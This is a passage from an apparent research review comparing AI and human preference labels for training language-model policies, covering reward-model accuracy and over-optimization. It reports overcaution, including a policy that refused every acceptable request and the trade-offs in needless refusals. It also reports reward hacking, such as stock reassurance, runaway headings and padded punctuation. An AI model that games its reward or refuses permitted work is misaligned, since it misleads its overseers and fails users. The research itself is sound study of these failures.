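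Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, had more success by choosing which labels to replace. GPT-4o first labeled every pair, using a fixed prompt with a task description, user-supplied principles and solved examples. A reward model trained on those labels then scored the same pairs. A label was more likely to be wrong when the scores contradicted it or were close together, so people relabeled some of those pairs. The researchers repeated this process several times, then used the final reward model to relabel the whole dataset. The table shows how often the finished policies beat the SFT baseline.

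| Training labels | Anthropic dialogues | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, with 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

On summaries, the policy trained on GPT-4o's labels and the one trained on human labels scored within a point of each other, much as in Lee and colleagues' study. On dialogues, the policy trained on human labels did much better, and the one trained on AI labels alone did no better than the baseline.

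The judge was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so these figures don't measure what people would prefer. The targeted mix also had an advantage over the human labels because a reward model had smoothed out inconsistencies in the mix's labels. Xu and colleagues credit this cleaning for the mix's lead. Their final reward model matched 91.8% of held-out labels on dialogues, while Lee and colleagues' models trained on human labels matched only 72% to 76% on Anthropic's dialogues. The labels that Xu and colleagues used as the human standard were therefore probably much more predictable than ordinary crowdworker labels.

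Results with a weak labeler depend on how much weight each label gets in training. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used labels from OPT-125M, a model far too small to apply a written principle reliably, to train a 13-billion-parameter policy with three related methods. GPT-4 judged the results. Averaged over Anthropic's dialogues and the Reddit summaries, policies trained on the weak labels did worse than those trained on human labels with all three methods, by 1 to 8 points. When the labels the weak model was confident about got more weight, its policies did better than those trained on human labels with all three methods, by about 3 to 7 points. The human labels were not weighted this way, so part of the gain may come from the weighting rather than the source of the labels.

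### Rules as a direct reward

In *Rule Based Rewards*, Mu and colleagues compared a policy trained on human safety labels, one trained on an AI grader's answers to fixed statements about each response, and one given no safety data. For the second policy, they weighted the grader's answers and added them to the score of a reward model trained on human helpfulness labels, rather than turning them into comparison labels.

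Researchers on the team judged the responses without knowing which policy had written them. The prompts included 283 requests that the policy should fulfill and 70 that it should refuse.

| Policy | Responses without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| AI-graded rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

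The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns, so it treats unsafe content and needless refusals as equally bad. The policy trained with the rules has a clearly higher F1 score, but the human-trained policy produced no unsafe content in this test. If we treat the two failure rates as directly comparable, the human-trained policy is better for anyone who considers an unsafe response more than about 4.5 times as bad as a needless refusal. Automated tests on public prompts showed the same trade-off.

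The human-trained policy was cautious partly because of how the team had assembled its training data. The policy from the first training run refused every acceptable request in the evaluation set. The researchers traced this to a shortage of examples in which annotators gave low ratings to refusals of harmless requests. They corrected the data and trained again, and the table shows the result of this second run. Some of the remaining gap may have the same cause, in which case better-balanced human data would shrink it.

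The judges also knew the safety policy well and worked with the people who had turned it into rules. They were therefore well qualified to judge whether a response followed the policy, but ordinary users might have judged differently.

Adding AI feedback based on the rules to a reward model that already included human safety labels reduced needless refusals by 16% compared with the human labels alone. The rules targeted a known fault, whereas Lee and colleagues' AI labels rated general quality, which the human labels already covered. This difference may explain why only the rules helped.

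### Simulated annotators

In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) asked whether researchers can use AI labels to find the best training method before paying for human labels. This requires only that methods rank in the same order under both kinds of label, even if AI labels produce worse policies.

AlpacaFarm uses 13 simulated annotators, built from several language models with different prompts. The prompts contain written guidelines and examples rather than principles from a constitution. For training, it also flips 25% of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. It trains policies on these labels with several methods and has simulated annotators judge the results. Separately, it trains policies on crowdworkers' labels for the same 10,000 instructions and has crowdworkers judge those. All the policies start from LLaMA 7B, and every win rate is against Davinci003, an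 OpenAI model.

The two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical order. That figure includes existing models such as GPT-4, which differ so much in quality that almost any judge would rank them correctly. Without them, six models remain and the correlation is 0.94, because the rankings reverse one pair of adjacent models. Two of the six learned from example responses instead of comparison labels, so the result is encouraging but covers only four methods of learning from comparisons.

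The researchers also had crowdworkers judge policies trained on AI labels, which makes this a direct test of the labels.

| Policy | Win rate judged by people |
|---|---|
| Trained on human labels | 55% |
| Trained on labels from one GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| SFT baseline | 44% |
| Trained on the noisy simulated labels | 43% |

Training on GPT-4's labels improved the policy a little over half as much as training on human labels did. Each win rate has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the five-point gap between them is only modest evidence that the human labels were better. The policy trained on GPT-4's labels had the lower win rate even though GPT-4 matched a majority of three people 65% of the time, about as often as another person did (66%).

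This test favored the human-trained policy because its training labels came from the same pool of crowdworkers who judged the policies. These crowdworkers preferred longer responses, and reinforcement learning more than doubled the length of that policy's output. This five-point gap may therefore differ from Lee and colleagues' even split partly because of the judges, as well as the labelers and tasks.

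The noise deliberately added to the simulated annotators' labels helps explain why the policy trained on them didn't improve. A quarter of the 10,000 labels were flipped, so the set carried about as much information as 2,500 unflipped labels. But the noise also made the simulation more realistic. With human labels, the win rate rose at first and then fell as training pushed the reward higher. Training on the noisy labels reproduced this decline, while training on GPT-4's consistent labels did not. Dubois and colleagues conclude that a noisy simulator is better for choosing a method and a consistent labeler is better for training a policy that people will use.

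### Recent evidence

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated Lee and colleagues' experiment with current models and human judges. The policies in that experiment were the smallest versions of a 2023 model family. The 2026 survey by Liu and colleagues still cites Lee and colleagues' paper for the claim that RLAIF can match RLHF on summaries and dialogue.

The closest recent evidence comes from *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which is by a different group from *EUDAIMONIA*. Ten AI agents were each given the same NVIDIA base model and six days to turn it into an assistant, using data and training methods of their choice. Visitors to a conference and a website then compared the assistants' answers without knowing which model had written them. The comparison included NVIDIA's own assistant, built from the same base model, as a reference.

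On an Elo-type scale, NVIDIA's assistant scored 1,182 and the best one trained by an AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, scored 1,161. After correction for length and formatting, they scored 1,095 and 1,094. By the corrected score, AI agents can build an assistant that people like about as much as a company's. But the assistants differed in far more than the source of their labels. All ten agents relied on public instruction data, and only six trained their assistants on preferences.

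In a second stage, each agent received the human votes on its own model and had three more days to improve it. Eight of the ten models narrowed their gap to NVIDIA's assistant, and the median gain across all ten was 28 points. Huang and colleagues gave no agents the extra time without the votes, so it's unclear how much the human feedback contributed. The model that gained most, trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, also gave much longer answers, with the median rising from 61 to 508 tokens. Its gain is measured after the length correction, but with a change that large, the result depends heavily on the correction being accurate.

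Other recent papers use AI labels but include no policy trained on human labels for comparison. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) used a language model to score responses on four fixed qualities, including truthfulness and helpfulness, and tested the resulting policies on benchmarks. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) built a training set of 1.25 million prompts without human annotators and used people only to rank the responses in an evaluation set. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) based the reward on written criteria for each prompt. In a small check, a human annotator blindly compared 150 pairs of responses and preferred the trained policy to the original model in 77, with 58 ties and 15 losses. This shows that the training helped, but not whether human labels would have helped more.

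Sometimes an AI both supplies the training labels and evaluates the resulting policy. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) used one simulator of human feedback to choose between responses during training and to produce the win rates. This makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but a policy can score well by learning preferences specific to the simulator. *AlpacaFarm* shows that simulated and human judges can disagree about whether training on simulated labels helps. Simulated judges gave the policy trained on noisy simulated labels a win rate of 46.8%, ten points above the SFT baseline. When crowdworkers judged a policy trained on the same labels, it scored a point below the baseline.

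## Whether closer agreement gives a better policy

Measuring agreement takes a few thousand labels, while measuring a policy's quality takes a full training run and human judges. Developers who choose a labeler or prompt by its agreement with human labels assume that closer agreement will produce a policy people like more. Lee and colleagues tested this assumption directly once, on summaries. The result supports it, but other results in the same paper fit it less well. All their labelers saw one fixed instruction per task rather than principles drawn from a list.

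### Two prompts, two policies

The researchers trained two summarization policies that differed only in the prompt PaLM 2 L read while labeling. Its labels agreed with people 76.1% of the time with the plain prompt, which had no written criterion, and 78.0% with the detailed prompt, which also asked for a chain of thought. People preferred the detailed-prompt policy's summaries to the plain-prompt policy's 59% of the time, or 55% after correction for length.

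The smaller lead is probably more accurate. Against the SFT baseline, the detailed-prompt policy won 67% of comparisons and the plain-prompt policy won 63%. From those rates, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the detailed-prompt policy would win 54% of head-to-head comparisons. The length-corrected rates, 63% and 59%, give the same prediction, which is close to the length-corrected head-to-head result of 55%.

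Even this lead could partly reflect chance, because Lee and colleagues trained only one policy per prompt. Their main summary policy used labels from the same detailed prompt, but its length-corrected win rate against the baseline was 59%, four points lower than in this experiment. The corrected win rate for training on human labels also varied, from 61% to 67%. Differences between training runs or rating sessions can therefore be as large as the difference between the two prompts. Lee and colleagues also caution that two policies are too few for a general conclusion.

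The new prompt may also have changed far more labels than the 1.9-point gain required. If it changed the labels on 10% of the 92,000 training pairs, that would be 9,200 labels, and any pattern in those changes could have improved the policy.

The reward models had given the opposite ranking, with 77.9% accuracy for the plain prompt and 74.2% for the detailed one. A developer choosing by reward-model accuracy would have picked the wrong prompt. Lee and colleagues conclude that the real test of a reward model is to train a policy with it and ask people to judge the result.

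### A much weaker labeler

PaLM 2 XS's labels agreed with people 62.7% of the time, about 15 points less than PaLM 2 L's. If a 1.9-point difference in agreement produced a 55–45 lead, and larger differences increased the lead at the same rate, a policy trained on the XS labels would lose about 83% of its comparisons with one trained on the L labels.

The policy trained on XS's labels beat the SFT baseline 68% of the time, and the one trained on L's labels beat it 71% of the time. After length correction, both won 59%. Lee and colleagues did not compare the two policies directly. The p-value for the uncorrected difference was 0.07, so the data are consistent with anything from no difference to a lead of about six points for the policy trained on L's labels. XS's labels may well be worse for training, but by much less than their lower agreement with human judgments suggests.

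This is possible because a policy learns from a very large number of rewards. A reward that favors the better response only somewhat more often than not can still improve the policy, provided its errors don't mostly favor the same kind of response. Many of XS's errors came from position bias, and after averaging over both orders, these did not necessarily train the policy toward any particular flaw.

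### Scoring responses during training

The same small labeler did better when the researchers used its ratings directly as the reward. In this method, which they call direct-RLAIF, PaLM 2 XS rates each response on a scale of 1 to 10 as the policy trains. The researchers average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability XS gives each one, and rescale the result to between −1 and 1. If XS gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 to ratings of 6, 7 and 8, the average is 7.1, which becomes a reward of about 0.36 if the rescaling is linear. The method doesn't need comparison labels or a reward model.

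| Source of the reward for summaries | Win rate against SFT baseline | Length-corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on PaLM 2 L's labels | 71% | 59% |
| Reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS's labels | 68% | 59% |
| PaLM 2 XS scoring directly | 74% | 65% |

People preferred the policy trained on direct scores to the one trained with a reward model fitted to XS's labels 60% of the time, or 56% after correcting for length. In helpful dialogue, direct scoring produced a policy with a 66% win rate over the baseline. The labeler and the starting policy were the same model in that test, so the policy improved without a stronger labeler.

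Lee and colleagues suggest two causes. A reward model trained to imitate the labeler loses some of the labeler's judgment. It also becomes stale, because it learned from the initial policy's responses and the responses it has to score grow less like them as the policy changes. The labeler avoids this problem because it wasn't trained on that narrow set of responses.

Position bias is another possible explanation, because it disappears when XS scores one response at a time. XS's scores may therefore have matched human judgments more often than its comparisons did. If so, the result would support the link between agreement and policy quality. Nobody reported how often the scores matched human judgments. Training a reward model on them would help show which explanation is right.

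Direct scoring requires running the labeler on every response during training, which is why Lee and colleagues used XS. With a reward model, even a very large labeler has to label the dataset only once.

### What agreement leaves out

The agreement rate counts every mistake equally. Suppose one labeler is wrong on 22% of summary pairs, all nearly tied, while another is wrong on 18%, including every pair in which one summary invents a fact. The second labeler has the higher agreement rate, but its labels reward summaries that invent facts.

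Some mismatches with human labels may not be labeler mistakes. Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, trained small models on part of Anthropic's human-labeled dialogues and had them label the rest without a written criterion. When a model's label differed from the human one, the model had picked the better response nearly half the time, by the researchers' measure. If that is right, changing all of those labels to match the human ones would raise agreement to 100% but barely improve the labels.

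Tao and Li also trained the same 1.3-billion-parameter policy with different labelers. Labelers with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters gave nearly equal results. GPT-4, which was not trained on the annotators' labels and used a fixed prompt in the style of Lee and colleagues, did no better than the smallest. However, a separate reward model scored the policies, and its scores may have favored those whose labelers had learned the annotators' habits. Tao and Li also used GPT-4 to compare policies trained on weak labels with policies trained on human labels, but on only 100 prompts, so the standard error is about five percentage points.

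The labeler's confidence also affects the policy, but agreement doesn't measure it. Anthropic's labelers gave near-certain probabilities when they wrote a chain of thought under randomly drawn principles. Limiting these probabilities to between 20% and 80% slightly improved the trained policies, and the researchers settled on limits of 40% and 60%, which improved them further. Agreement stayed the same because lowering a probability from 97% to 60%, for example, doesn't change which response the label favors. The researchers reported that policies trained without the limits gave more extreme responses.

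### Over-optimization

A policy's reward can keep rising after its responses have stopped improving. Anthropic's over-trained constitutional policies, for example, gave stock reassurance. When a user asked whether white people are superior to other races, one policy rejected the idea, then told the user they were valued and worthy and offered to listen if they wanted to talk more.

A small flaw in the reward is enough to cause this. Suppose the reward model gives a reassuring sentence 0.3 extra points wherever it appears, and the SFT baseline includes the sentence in one response in a hundred. Under the penalty in Lee and colleagues' experiments, always including the sentence raises the objective by about 0.28 through the reward and lowers it by 0.05 × ln(100), or about 0.23, through the divergence. The objective is therefore higher when the policy adds the sentence to every answer.

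More accurate labels might not prevent this. A labeler sees one conversation at a time, and in each one the reassuring response may really be a little kinder. The problem is the repetition across conversations, which the labeler can't see in any single comparison.

Labels with no mistakes can still produce a policy whose responses are far from any in the labeled data. In an extreme case from *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) defined a better response as one with more bold headings, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two. The model's average rose from 5.9 headings per response before training to 81.1 afterwards, with nearly every word turned into a heading.

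Human labels don't remove the problem either. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, policies trained on human labels and policies trained on AI labels both often ended their summaries with superfluous periods or spaces. The researchers suspected reward hacking and deleted the extra characters before people judged the summaries.

### Reward-model benchmarks and policy results

Newer studies have trained policies with many reward models to see whether a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark predicts how well the policy performs. None of them used principles from a constitution, and most evaluated the policies with benchmarks rather than human judges. They still test whether a model that picks the right response in a fixed set of pairs is also a good source of reward.

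*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compares reward models' benchmark scores with their results in best-of-N sampling and in training. In best-of-N sampling, a fixed model writes several responses and the reward model picks one. With 16 responses per prompt, the benchmark scores of 113 reward models had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The researchers also used 17 reward models to train policies from a model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The weakest reward models produced worse policies, but reward models with benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies that averaged around 60 on those tests.

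Accuracy thus seems to matter up to a point in policy training, after which other factors matter more. Results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy came from different model families or training lines, or were trained on different prompts. Unlike best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model unchanged, training can move the policy towards responses that the reward model scores wrongly. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary for good policy training but not sufficient.

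*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* shows how much the result can depend on the policy. Its method, POLAR, trains a reward model to recognize whether two responses came from the same model, then fine-tunes it on human rankings. During policy training, the reward model scores each response by comparing it with a reference response. Versions with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters predicted human preferences about equally well, but the policies trained with them scored differently across 20 benchmarks.

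| Policy | Before training | With 1.8B reward model | With 7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3 8B | 56.5 | 62.6 | 63.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47.4 | 52.7 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55.0 | 60.4 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 64.5 | 68.6 | 70.5 |

Using the larger reward model instead of the smaller one raised the Llama policy's score by 3.6 points, but raised the InternLM3 and Qwen2.5 7B scores by only about 0.6 each. Without the pretraining step, both reward models were still competitive at predicting preferences, but the InternLM3 policy scored 3.2 points lower with the smaller reward model and 2.4 points lower with the larger. The preference tests apparently did not measure something that mattered in training.

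A benchmark may also measure the wrong kind of preference. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), researchers trained policies with 17 reward models. Accuracy on a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy results, while accuracy on their own benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) likewise reports that its benchmark of individual preferences predicts policy results better than existing benchmarks. Both comparisons come from the benchmarks' creators, but it seems plausible that developers should measure agreement on the prompts the policy will receive and with the kind of people it will serve.

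Even on a suitable benchmark, a judge can choose correctly for bad reasons. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two judges that explain their choices, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, whose accuracies differed by at most 0.6 points on three benchmarks. Each judge then supplied the reward for training the same 8-billion-parameter policy. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's quality kept improving only with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

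The researchers had Gemini 3 Pro check each judge's explanations against reference explanations. On HelpSteer3, the explanations failed this check for 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct choices and 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. In one illustration, a judge correctly picks a comforting reply to someone whose presentation went badly, but gives the reply's bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained on that judge's rewards may learn to use bulleted lists rather than comfort people.

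Across the seven judges that Lai and colleagues used to train policies, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with policy quality, depending on the benchmark. A stricter score, which also required the right reasons, had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.96. Much of this gap is due to one judge, RRM-32B. For the other six, which are closely related, the published scores give correlations of 0.65 to 0.81 for accuracy and 0.81 to 0.92 for the stricter score. Accuracy was therefore a fair guide to policy quality among those six, but it did not predict RRM-32B's failure.

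Some of the six were also exceptions. Rewarding an 8-billion-parameter judge only for correct choices raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 82.7% to 89.2%, but a policy trained with the more accurate judge averaged 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 of a policy trained with the original judge.

### Gains from a stronger labeler

A policy trained on AI labels may also improve mainly because the labels come from a stronger model than its earlier training data did, rather than because it learned from comparisons. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) notes that many open models were trained first on example responses from GPT-3.5 and then on comparison labels from GPT-4.

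To test this, they fine-tuned several base models on GPT-3.5's responses to 10% of their prompts, then trained them on GPT-4's preference labels for the other 90%. GPT-4 also judged the results, using the same fixed prompt as for labeling. Training on its labels raised most models' win rates against an older OpenAI model by more than ten percentage points. But fine-tuning on GPT-4's own responses, without any preference labels, did as well or better for every base model. When GPT-4 supplied both the example responses and the labels, training on the labels added little or nothing. Results were similar when Claude replaced GPT-4.

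Sharma and colleagues explain this with a simplified problem in which a model chooses among 100 possible responses. A strong model's responses rank around the 80th percentile and a weak model's around the 40th. Imitating the strong model moves the weak one directly towards the 80th percentile. Feedback on the weak model's own responses can only change how often it gives each one:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

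With β set to 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.5 multiplies a response's relative probability by about 148. A response that started at one in a million would still appear about once in 7,000 samples. The labeled pairs would also rarely contain such a response, so the reward model could learn little about its value.

The objection is that AI labels may not be worth collecting when the labeler could write examples instead. This doesn't undermine Lee and colleagues' comparison of human and AI labels, since both policies started from the same baseline. But they did not train PaLM 2 XS on summaries written by PaLM 2 L, which might have worked as well as training it on PaLM 2 L's labels. Their direct-scoring result for helpfulness answers the objection better, because that training used no stronger model.

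Sharma and colleagues don't extend their claim to human feedback, because people often find it easier to recognize a good answer than to write one. They add that AI feedback could still be valuable if the compared responses include good ones and the labels are accurate. Using GPT-4 as both labeler and judge could have biased the results in either direction. It should have favored the policies trained on GPT-4's labels, which makes it more surprising that they didn't win. But GPT-4 may also favor text that resembles its own, which would help the models that imitated it.

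Later experiments show that a model can learn things from comparisons that it can't learn from imitation. Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on pairs of responses that all came from weaker models. Imitating the preferred responses lowered its average score on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while learning from the comparisons raised it to 64.5. When they instead trained the model to prefer its own responses to those of a smaller Llama model, its average rose to 64.3. Training on the same pairs with the labels reversed lowered it to 63.2.

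The POLAR paper also tested imitation. Fine-tuning InternLM3 8B directly on the reference responses left its average at 56.4, but using the same references to calculate a reward raised it to 63.2. Qwen2.5 32B reached 65.8 by imitation and 70.5 with the reward. These policies had already been instruction-tuned, while Sharma and colleagues started from base models. Imitation probably helps most when the examples are much better than what the model already writes, and comparisons can still help once that advantage is gone.

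In their largest test, Geng and colleagues replaced the AI labeler with a fixed rule, always preferring a response from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 to one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version. The rule ignores what the responses say, so it must sometimes favor the worse one. They used the same prompts and starting model as Tülu 3, an open model trained on large models' responses, which GPT-4o had scored at a cost of about $10,000. The resulting policy matched Tülu 3's average on 11 benchmarks, but no human judges compared the two.
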